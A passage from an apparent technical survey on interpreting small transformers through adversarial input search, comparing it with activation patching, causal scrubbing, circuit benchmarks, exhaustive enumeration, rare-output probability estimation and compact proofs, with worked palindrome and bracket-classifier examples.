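The most direct test is to split the readout into the intended signal and the interference. If the circuit reads feature 1 with a vector v, then

v · h = (v · w₁)x₁ + Σⱼ≠₁ (v · wⱼ)xⱼ.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from other features.

Suppose a classifier accepts 2 7 4 1 1 4 9 2, and its mismatch readout, the sum of signal and interference, is close to zero. If the signal is 1 and the interference is −1, overlap between features has cancelled a mismatch that the model detected. If the signal is 0 because the model never compared the second pair (7 and 9), the model may be relying on the other pairs as a shortcut. If the signal is 0.05 because a head averaged the mismatch with many matching pairs, the algorithm is too imprecise.

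To confirm the first explanation, the researcher can subtract the interference from this readout while leaving the other features in place for the rest of the model. If the classifier then rejects the string, interference caused the error. Deleting the other features would be less conclusive because other parts of the model may depend on them.

Other tests do not require knowing every feature direction:

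| Test | Interference | Fragile feature | Approximate algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace tokens that the rule treats as interchangeable | The error depends on particular tokens | The error remains while the shortcut still applies | The error usually remains |
| Retrain with more dimensions | Errors become rarer if the overlap falls | Errors remain | Errors remain if the method stays the same |
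| Add training examples on which the shortcut fails | Errors may remain | Errors become rarer | Errors remain if the model cannot learn a better method |
| Change the length or the number of relevant tokens | No regular pattern | The error depends on whether the shortcut still applies | Errors follow the method's formula |

Retraining with more dimensions is an imperfect test of interference, since a wider model may learn a different algorithm or leave much of the added space unused. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer before the output. As they increased weight decay, which penalises large weights, the number of dimensions that the representations effectively used fell from 29 to 6. Attacks also followed the overlaps between class directions more closely, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researcher should therefore measure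 the overlap after retraining.

New training examples can also change the overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to represent features that occur together in orthogonal directions, or side by side if there aren't enough dimensions. Adding near-palindromes could therefore reduce interference as well as discourage a shortcut. If the errors disappear, the researcher still has to check whether the model now compares more pairs or detects the same mismatch signal with less interference.

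Testing whether an adversarial input also works on a second model does little to show which explanation is correct, because the two models may share an arrangement of feature directions, a shortcut or an approximate algorithm. The test is more informative if the researcher knows that the models differ in one of these respects.

### From continuous inputs to tokens

In the toy networks, an attacker can change many features slightly at once. Suppose a feature's readout overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features, and the attacker may change every feature by 0.05. The readout can then move by 0.05 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 0.55, compared with 0.05 if all the directions are orthogonal.

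A token search doesn't have this freedom, because changing one digit replaces its whole embedding and there are only nine alternatives. Each alternative may switch on one interfering feature that helps cause an error and switch off another, so a combination of features that would cause an error may not correspond to any valid string. But a token swap can switch a feature fully on, and a rule-based search sets no limit on the size of the change. The toy results show that interference can cause errors, but their error rates don't reliably predict how often a token search will succeed.

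A model trained on one task may also need less superposition than a language model. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which calculates logits for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions. A palindrome classifier has only two answers, so their directions need not overlap. Interference is more plausible inside an attention head, which typically works in fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Overlapping letter directions could contribute to head 10.10's push towards Q in GPT-2 Small, but nobody has established this.

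Attention also makes the effect of interference harder to predict than in a linear classifier. Interference in the QK calculation can make a head attend to the wrong position, and the head may then accurately copy the wrong information. The final readout would show little interference even though overlap between features caused the error, so the researcher would have to split the attention scores as well.

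The calculation requires estimates of the feature directions, which are known exactly only in toy networks. If a sparse autoencoder merges two features or splits one into several, the estimated overlaps may be wrong. Such errors would be easier to detect in a palindrome classifier, because the researcher can vary the digits systematically and compare the estimated mismatch signal with the actual mismatches.

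## Comparison with patching, attribution and causal scrubbing

A successful gradient search returns an input that the model gets wrong, but it does not identify the component responsible. Activation patching and logit attribution can point to a component, but only on inputs the researcher already has. Causal scrubbing also uses existing inputs and tests a whole explanation of the model at once.

| Method | What varies | What the researcher measures | What it can miss |
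|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | Tokens at the free positions | The model's logit difference | The cause of the error, and errors that need another mask or length |
| Activation patching | One component's output | The change in the logit difference | Components that matter only on other inputs or in combination |
| Logit attribution | Nothing | Each component's direct contribution | Effects that pass through later components |
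| Activation maximisation | Tokens | The activation of a neuron or other internal quantity | What the component does on typical inputs |
| Causal scrubbing | Every activation that a hypothesis allows to vary | The loss after the swaps | Mistakes in the hypothesis that the dataset doesn't expose |
| Worst-case circuit evaluation | The input and the replacement input | The gap between the circuit's output and the model's | Errors that the circuit and the model share |

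### Patching a failing input

Researchers usually average patching results over a dataset, which can hide the cause of a rare error. If replacing a head's output changes the logit difference by 5 on one input in 10,000 and has no effect on the others, the average change is only 0.0005. A researcher would probably leave that head out of the circuit, even though its effect is obvious on the failing input.

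A search also produces a good comparison input for patching if the user saves the last string that the model classified correctly before the failure. When few positions are free, this string differs from the failing one in only one or two tokens.

**Example of patching a failure.** The search starts from 2 7 4 1 1 4 3 2, which the palindrome classifier correctly rejects with a logit difference of 3.0. It ends at 2 7 4 1 1 4 9 2, where the difference is −1.8. The researcher runs the failing string again, but inserts one head's output from the starting string. If the difference rises to 2.4, the replacement has closed

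(2.4 − (−1.8)) / (3.0 − (−1.8)) = 87.5%

of the gap.

This head therefore carries most of the information that separates the two strings. If it is a second-layer head, patching the first-layer heads in the same way would show whether the error began there. The reverse patch, from the failing run into the correct one, shows whether this head's output alone is enough to cause the error.

### Benchmarks for circuits

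Current benchmarks mostly measure how well a circuit reproduces a model's ordinary behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods for finding circuits on four tasks and five models. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the replacement activations, so that every method faces the same test. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

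where m is the difference between two answers' logits, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the model.

Faithfulness depends on how many connections the circuit includes. *MIB* therefore tests circuits of many sizes and averages |1 − f|, where f is faithfulness and 0 is the best score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) shows why a single faithfulness cut-off can mislead. It compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one on naming a gift's recipient. At 70% faithfulness, the standard model needed 512 connections and the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. At 95%, the standard model needed 16,000 and the adversarially trained model needed 2,000.

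The faithfulness formula can break down on the inputs that an adversarial search finds. Suppose the logit difference is −0.5 for the full model, −0.4 for the empty circuit and +0.6 for the proposed circuit. Faithfulness is then 1.0 / (−0.1) = −10, mainly because the denominator is so small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a real case. On one version of a question about coloured boxes, the full model scored almost the same as the empty circuit, and the estimated noise in faithfulness was about 122 percentage points. For failing inputs, it is safer to report the logit differences themselves.

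One part of *MIB* tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition. It discards every example in which the model answers the original or the counterfactual prompt wrongly. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending it to explain failures, but until someone does, a high score is little evidence that a method can explain an adversarial input.

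A researcher could also compare the circuit found on failing inputs with the one found on similar inputs that the model gets right. *Certified Circuits* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for image models, between ordinary images and unusual ones. It measures overlap as the number of components that the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

### The limits of examining components one at a time

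Patching one connection at a time measures its effect exactly, but the result may be a poor guide to the circuit. In *MIB*, exact patching scored 0.02 (lower is better) on the recipient task in GPT-2 Small, but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where a method that estimates the effects from gradients scored 0.02. Random circuits scored about 0.7 on both models.

Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow. They also suggest that the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing several together. For example, if two connections carry the same evidence and either one is enough, removing only one has no effect. A researcher who ranks connections by their separate effects would then discard both, and the circuit would fail.

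Inspecting a component without intervening on it is even less reliable. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on a Dyck grammar, which generates balanced brackets of several types. A person would normally solve this task with a stack, matching each closing bracket to the last unmatched opening one. Researchers had already reported attention heads that seemed to do the same.

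Wen, Li and colleagues trained two-layer models that all reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of the models' attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The patterns also varied greatly with the random starting weights. On one string, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. Constraining the first layer reduced the average difference between models to 0.24, so the variation depends on the model's design.

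They also prove that a two-layer transformer can generate balanced brackets of any length while attending evenly to all earlier tokens. An even attention pattern is therefore not evidence that a head is unimportant. Inspecting a single weight matrix is similarly limited, since two transformers that compute different functions can share that matrix.

Wen, Li and colleagues say that these results don't contradict research on whole circuits. Their analysis even suggests an adversarial input that doesn't depend on any particular attention pattern. A matched pair of brackets should not affect later predictions, so the contributions of its two brackets to the attention output should cancel. If each pair instead leaves a remainder of 0.02 in the same direction, 50 pairs add up to 1.0, which can be as large as a useful signal. Inserting many matched pairs should then cause errors. When the researchers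 trained models to reduce this remainder, accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets improved.

### Maximising a neuron's activation

The machinery of adversarial search can also reveal what makes an internal component respond. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search for text that strongly activates a chosen neuron. They describe the main difference from adversarial attacks as one of target, which is an internal quantity instead of the model's output. For a text t of n tokens, they maximise

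f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of the tokens in t),

where f(t) is the neuron's activation. The second term favours fluent text, like the one in the objective of Guo and colleagues, and a larger λ gives it more weight.

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) keeps eight texts, each with a different λ. At every step, it uses gradients to shortlist 512 replacement tokens for each position, creates 32 variants of each text by changing one token, and runs the model on all of them. It then keeps the best variant for each λ. This is the shortlist search described earlier, with a different objective and several texts at once.

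EPO was applied to Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. One neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and to the misspelling "exmaple". It responded even more strongly to odd combinations of these phrases, which rarely occur in ordinary text. This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which a researcher who had only looked through a dataset would probably have missed.

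The search gives a less reliable picture of what the neuron usually does. Many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5, and the neuron responded mainly to phrases about examples only above that level. The result also depended on the starting text. Over 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can easily miss the strongest triggers.

When the text has to be natural, scanning a dataset can work as well as gradient-based search. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens on random directions in the residual stream. EPO reached higher values when it could produce any text, but the scan did slightly better when they restricted EPO to reasonably natural text.

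A neuron has no correct activation, so a high value is not an error. But the method could test a suspicion raised by an adversarial search. In the acronym study, head 10.10 pushed GPT-2 Small towards Q on many failing prompts. A researcher could search for third words that maximise this push, whether or not the model's final answer is wrong. If the strongest triggers begin with many different letters, the head's behaviour depends little on A or S.

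Candidates from such a search need the same scrutiny as those from a search for errors. Thompson and colleagues also looked for texts that make the model predict a chosen word, such as "dog". They had to reject any text containing that word, because otherwise the search often repeated it. *ContextBench* (2025) adds a step to EPO that keeps the tokens with the highest activation unchanged and has another language model rewrite the rest. This step in effect chooses the mask automatically.

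### Causal scrubbing of the bracket classifier

A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a head only checks whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, its output on one string with equal numbers should work just as well on another. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns this idea into a general test. It makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows in a single run and measures how much the model's performance drops.

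The bracket classifier described earlier shows how this works. The researchers' initial hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check for equal numbers, that head 2.1 checks for an opening bracket that is never closed, and that no other component matters to the final classification. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a reference string and note whether it is balanced.
2. Replace the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with their outputs on other random strings that give the same result on the equal-numbers check.
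3. Replace the output of head 2.1 with its output on a string that gives the same result on the unclosed-bracket check, and take everything else from an unrelated string.
4. Calculate the loss using the correct label of the reference string.

The normal model had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the labels at random raised it to 4.30. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this gap that the model recovers:

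recovered loss = (4.30 − loss after the swaps) / (4.30 − 0.0003).

| Hypothesis | Loss after the swaps | Recovered loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check for equal numbers, and head 2.1 for unclosed brackets | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The refined version, with details of how the three heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

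The initial hypothesis allowed head 2.0's output on a balanced string to be replaced with its output on a string such as )(, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but begins with a closing bracket. Head 2.0's output on )( indicates an unbalanced string, so the swap pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The refined hypothesis ruled out such swaps, which reduced the average loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65.

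The detailed hypothesis allows many more swaps, with up to 51 different strings supplying activations for one answer, so small inaccuracies add up. Head 2.1 is especially sensitive to them because evidence of an unclosed bracket at any one position can make it reject the whole string.

These percentages make the hypotheses look better than they are. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, or 87% on the same scale. The initial hypothesis barely beats this, and the detailed one does much worse. But the scrubbed model under the detailed hypothesis still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so it kept useful information. When it was wrong, it often gave the wrong answer a very high probability, which raises the loss sharply.

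### Mistakes that causal scrubbing can miss

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. The initial bracket hypothesis shows a mild form of this problem. It left out the check on the first bracket, but the omission showed up on relatively few strings, and the 88% score did not indicate what was missing.

The problem could be much worse for palindromes. Suppose a researcher claims that a head checks all ten pairs of a twenty-digit string, but it actually ignores the second pair. The claim gives the wrong value only when the second pair is the sole mismatch, which happens in about nine out of ten billion random strings. A dataset of 100,000 palindromes and random strings would almost certainly contain no such string, so the false claim would pass.

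An adversarial search could supply these cases. Under the hypothesis, any two non-palindromes are interchangeable for this head, but on a string with only the second pair mismatched, the head produces the kind of output it would for a palindrome. Swapping that output into a run on another non-palindrome would damage the answer. Random draws would rarely select the failing strings unless they made up a noticeable share of the dataset. Redwood's scores for the bracket classifier come only from random strings.

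A hypothesis can also score higher because the swaps remove harmful noise. In one experiment on head 2.1, the researchers recovered 77% of the loss when they took all of the head's input at each position from a single string. They then took parts of that input from different strings. This should have been a stricter test, but the score rose to 84%. The parts tended to contain stray evidence of imbalance on the same strings, so mixing parts from different strings diluted that evidence.

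If two such parts each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their sum has a variance of 3.6. Drawing them from separate strings reduces the variance of the sum to 2. The researchers concluded that the higher score was not legitimate and suggested letting an adversary choose the most damaging swaps that a hypothesis permits, which here would bring the score back to 77%.

Causal scrubbing has been more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them. Redwood Research used it to test a standard account of how a two-layer language model continues repeated text, and the account recovered only 35% of the performance. Adding several missing routes raised this to 86%. One of the researchers later wrote that few people had adopted causal scrubbing, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. A commenter replied that it had worked fairly well on very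 small models, which are also the easiest to search for adversarial inputs.

### When the explanation fails but the model does not

A circuit can give the wrong answer on an input that the model gets right. It can also give the right answer where the model fails, as the isolated circuit for the recipient task did on sentences that repeated both names. An error in the model is therefore a separate finding from an error in the explanation.

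| | The circuit agrees with the model | The circuit disagrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | The explanation covers this input | The explanation fails |
| The model is wrong | The circuit reproduces the error | The error involves something outside the circuit |

Misclassification search looks for inputs in the bottom row. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for inputs in the right-hand column. It uses "adversarial" for inputs on which the circuit departs furthest from the model, even if the model answers correctly. It finds these inputs by random sampling, without gradients.

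Their measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If M(k) and C(k) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token k, then

D(M ‖ C) = Σₖ M(k) ln( M(k) / C(k) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when the circuit assigns very low probability to the model's likely answers. If the model assigns all its probability to one answer and the circuit gives that answer 0.6%, the divergence is ln(1/0.006), or about 5.1.

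They tested three published circuits. One predicts the recipient of a gift, one completes a range of years with a later year, and one predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each circuit, they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and combined them into a million pairs. In each pair, the circuit processed the ordinary prompt, while the rest of the model received activations from the replacement prompt.

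| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | 99th percentile, any pairing | Maximum, any pairing | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift recipient | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In the matched pairs, the replacement prompt shares most of its details with the original, as it did when researchers first found these circuits. For the recipient task, only the names differ. The means are much lower for these pairs, so most of the average divergence came from changing details such as the place and the object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that these details shouldn't matter, because the published mechanism depends only on names.

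That argument is fair, but the KL divergence also measures behavior that the circuit isn't meant to explain. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by how strongly it prefers one name to the other. In the worst pair, the model correctly answers "Tiffany", while the circuit's most likely answer is "them". A circuit could prefer "Tiffany" to the other name and still have a large divergence because of "them". The worst matched pairs are clearer failures, because in all ten that the paper lists, the circuit chose the repeated name, often with great confidence, while the model chose the correct one.

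### Romantic objects and other patterns

The recipient circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. They support this by grouping all the pairs by object. This is better evidence than the ten worst cases, because four of those ten, including the worst, involve a basketball, and the four with a kiss all use the same original sentence.

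Gender may be part of the explanation. In all ten cases, the correct answer is a name that usually belongs to a woman, and the replacement sentence contains only names that usually belong to men. Activations from the replacement sentence could therefore carry misleading information about gender. Comparing sentences about a kiss and a basketball that use the same names would help separate the two explanations.

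For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt. That prompt contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually predicted "file" even though that word was not in the original prompt. So some route outside the circuit must carry information about parameters. By contrast, the year circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

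The absolute divergences need some caution. In one of the ten worst recipient pairs, the reported divergence was 13.50, although the model and the circuit both ranked "Allison" first. The circuit's top token, out of 50,257, must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, so if the model were certain of that token, the divergence could not exceed ln(50,257), about 10.8. The model was not completely certain, but "Allison" led its next choice by 4.5 logits. The divergences and the listed answers may come from different calculations, so both are worth recomputing.

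### What the sample-size bound covers

The researchers also calculate how many random samples are enough to bound a high percentile of the divergence. To bound the true p-th percentile with n independent samples, they choose a small margin ε and take the sample that ranks ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ from the bottom. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true percentile is

P(Y ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1) ≥ 1 − exp(−2nε²),

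where Y follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p.

For p = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, the exact formula requires 1,049 samples for 95% confidence. The researcher then uses the sixth-highest divergence, because about ten of the samples should come from the worst 1% of the distribution and there is a 95% chance that at least six do. The simpler exponential bound would require 59,915 samples.

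The million pairs are not independent because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. To calculate confidence, the researchers therefore treat them as only 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% for the same percentile and margin.

This bound does not restrict the worst 1% of cases, so a circuit could satisfy it and still fail completely on one prompt in a thousand. The bound also applies only to prompts from the same distribution, and the recipient dataset contained just eight objects.

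### Optimising the divergence with gradients

Gradient search could look for larger divergences than random sampling finds, because both the model and the circuit are differentiable. The user would fix the sentence template, let the names, place and object vary within suitable lists, and use one shared vector for the repeated name. The search would then maximise

J(x) = (1/K) Σₖ D( M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃ₖ) ),

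where x is the prompt and x̃₁ to x̃_K are random replacement prompts. Averaging over several replacements makes it less likely that the search merely finds an unlucky pairing.

One could instead optimise the replacement prompt and keep the original prompt fixed. This would search for information that enters through components outside the circuit. It might find the "file" parameter quickly, for example, but it would not help much in identifying which original prompts are difficult.

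Neither search needs the correct answer, so an outdated label is no longer a problem. But the KL divergence shares a weakness with cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the circuit's logits is C − M, which nearly vanishes when the circuit and the model both put almost all their probability on the same token. The gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's is likely to work better. It also restricts the test to the choice between names, which is what the recipient circuit is meant to explain.

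With eight objects, trying each one is simpler than using gradients. Gradient search becomes more attractive if the gift can be any noun, particularly since the researchers suspect the circuit could do very badly on untested objects. A fair comparison would give random sampling the same computation. Any prompt the search finds would show that the explanation can fail, but not how often, because the sample-size bound does not apply to optimised inputs.

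The same calculation is useful after an ordinary search for model errors. If the recipient circuit reproduces an error with many replacement prompts, the researcher could begin by patching its 26 heads instead of all 144. Otherwise, it is better to start with the components and connections outside the circuit.

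## Comparison with sampling, enumeration and proof

A failed gradient search is stronger evidence that a model has no errors if the search had a high chance of finding one that existed. If that chance is 80%, a failed search multiplies the odds that there is an error by 0.2. But nobody knows this chance for a new model, and it depends on the kind of error. In Acelas's copying model, the gradient may not help the search until the last number of a hidden pattern is in place, so even a hundred failed searches would be only weak evidence that the model has no errors.

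If a model answers all n random inputs correctly, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 100,000 random strings of twenty digits, the bound is 0.003%, so up to three quadrillion strings could still fail. As with the percentile bound for circuits, inputs from a gradient search don't count towards n. Only an exhaustive test or a proof can show that no failing input exists.

### The cost of trying every input

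Exhaustively testing k free positions with V candidates each takes Vᵏ forward passes. The times below assume a million forward passes per second, an invented but plausible speed for a very small model.

| Inputs | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers from 0 to 112 | 12,769 | 0.01 seconds |
| One to seven symbols from a set of six | 335,922 | 0.3 seconds |
| Four numbers from 0 to 63 | 16.8 million | 17 seconds |
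| Ten symbols from a set of ten | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| Forty brackets | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| Twenty digits | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

A gradient run of 100 steps takes about as much compute as 300 forward passes. Trying every combination of ten digits takes less compute than one run for two positions, about as much as three runs for three positions, and as much as 3,300 runs for six, where gradient search becomes attractive. Enumeration is usually the better choice for a single free position, such as the third word of an acronym.

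The user can often enumerate the important part of a large input space. There are 1.1 trillion bracket strings of length 40, but only 6.6 billion are balanced, so checking whether Redwood's classifier ever rejects a balanced string of that length would take under two hours at the same speed. The strings that should be hardest for its mechanism to classify are the roughly 11 billion that have 19 opening and 21 closing brackets and pass its other checks.

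Symmetry can reduce the number further. The ten-symbol row describes Bau Lab's counting puzzle, whose transformer has no positional embeddings. If its positions can all attend to one another, the order of the first nine tokens doesn't affect the output at the last one. The ten billion sequences then reduce to 486,200 cases, one for each combination of a last token and an unordered collection of nine others. A causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier ones, would break this symmetry.

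### Exhaustive tests of small models

Testing every input can show where errors cluster. The one-layer transformer described earlier, with about 180 errors on 12,769 inputs, comes from Stephen Casper's second interpretability challenge. Casper invented a rule that labels pairs of numbers 0 or 1, trained the model on half of the pairs, and asked others to recover the rule. The correct labels and the model's answers each fit in an image with one pixel per pair.

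Comparing the two images shows every error and its surroundings. Casper noticed that the model seems to make mistakes only near curved boundaries between the labels, while it handles irregularly spaced horizontal bars well. A gradient search would return individual errors, possibly many from the same boundary, and could not show that the rest of the grid has none. Even with every error visible, Casper considered the reason for their pattern unsolved.

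Sampling can also miss errors in a very small input space. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied transformers designed to be converted into readable Python code after training. In one task, the model labels each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so 1 5 1 2 should give 2 1 2 1. One program scored 100% on its sampled test set, but when given seven copies of 4, it answered 6 at every position instead of 7.

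The code showed that the program counted seven correctly, but its largest possible answer was six because no training example had required a seven. A gradient search would also have had trouble here, because the margin loss needs the logit of the correct answer and this program had no logit for seven.

Lee and colleagues then ran a second model with the same configuration on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42 of them, each of which contained one value six or seven times. Only six of the lists consist of seven copies of one symbol, so a missing label could explain at most six of the errors. A uniform random sample of 1,000 lists would miss all 42 about 88% of the time. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models handled every input correctly.

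Measuring accuracy per token can hide far more common errors. On a task where the model ranks values by frequency, the best baseline model got 82.89% of output tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. On addition, the figures were 75.12% and 2.73%. This report defines adversarial inputs by the whole answer, so most random inputs to these two models would qualify and a search would be unnecessary.

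Enumeration can remain practical for larger models because the compute it needs depends mainly on the number of inputs. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with 12,000, one million and 50 million parameters on tasks with about a hundred inputs and evaluated every input throughout training. The results apply only to the trained model under test, so a retrained model needs its own exhaustive test. Ootani reports earlier experiments in which changing only the floating-point environment altered whether 16–19% of training runs eventually generalised.

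A small model can be hard to understand even with a complete table of its answers. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks, including transformers, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. According to *AlgZoo*, the field is not close to fully understanding them.

### Estimating the rate of a rare output

For larger input spaces, a user may want to know how often a failure occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the probability that a random input makes a language model choose a particular token t:

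P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from a distribution D.

A gradient search returns an example of the output, not its probability.

They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and selected target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The total was about 103 billion forward passes, ten times as many as an exhaustive test of Bau Lab's counting model would need.

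Each estimation method then had a budget of only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many random samples, an output with a probability of one in ten million appears at least once in about 0.65% of attempts. Random sampling therefore usually gives an estimate of zero, as it would for an output a thousand times rarer.

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution q, under which the output is more common. To correct for the change, it counts each success as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the input's original probability.

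As an example of importance sampling, suppose only one string causes an error, and its probability is one in a million. The user samples from a distribution that gives this string a probability of 0.1. In 1,000 samples it appears about 100 times, and each appearance has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. The estimated probability of an error is then about 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = 0.000001, which is the true probability.

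Wu and Hilton use gradients to construct q in two ways. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately:

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v)/T).

Here sᵢ(v) is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to token v at position i, averaged over many inputs, and T is a temperature. HotFlip ranks swaps by nearly the same score. A low temperature concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring tokens. The scores and q depend on each other, so the method updates them in turn.

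Like the token probabilities of Guo and colleagues, ITGIS treats each position independently, so it also produces mixtures when the output requires two tokens to match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by walking through complete inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token, and accepts or rejects the change at random. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t is the target's logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking chat models. Unlike a greedy search, the walk sometimes accepts a lower logit, which helps it leave local optima.

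### Extrapolating from activations

Both importance-sampling methods give an estimate of zero if they find no inputs that produce the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the outputs as random.

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a target token without finding an input that produces it. One such method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), runs the model on n ordinary inputs and splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It then combines every a with every b to make n² artificial activations, and calculates the share that would produce the target token.

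For example, suppose the output requires a rare value of a and a rare value of b, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have the right a and 6.6 the right b, but probably none has both. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives about 43 successes among 4.3 billion pairs, or one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but too high if the rare values occur together less often than independence would imply.

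In the experiments, both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD. ITGIS worked better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones, where interactions between tokens probably matter more. A simpler form of extrapolation, which fits a normal distribution to the logit difference, barely improved on giving the same estimate for every token.

The ranking depends partly on how the researchers scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, they used

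loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

Parulekar and Liu (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026) object that a real user wouldn't have those true probabilities. They repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens.

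They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It starts with a population of artificial activations and keeps those in which the target's logit is closest to being the largest. It then copies the survivors, moves them randomly, and repeats the selection with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. For example, thirty stages with a survival rate of one half give 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion.

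With a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a loss that heavily penalises underestimates, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The staged method also assumes a distribution of activations, and some of its worst underestimates occurred where that assumption was wrong. Like an unrestricted gradient search over embeddings, it can reach vectors that no real input produces.

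The same methods could estimate the error rate of a palindrome classifier. Among random strings of twenty digits, one in ten billion is a palindrome and nine in a billion have exactly one mismatched pair. Suppose the classifier accepts every palindrome, 5% of the strings with one mismatch, and nothing else. It then answers "palindrome" with probability 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.05 × 9 × 10⁻⁹ = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Subtracting the palindromes leaves an error rate of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so about 82% of the random strings that the classifier accepts are errors. The estimate would have to be precise, because the "palindrome" answer is slightly rarer than any output that Wu and Hilton tested.

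### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

An exhaustive test is also a proof, since it establishes the model's exact accuracy on the inputs it covers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the model works. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of lists.

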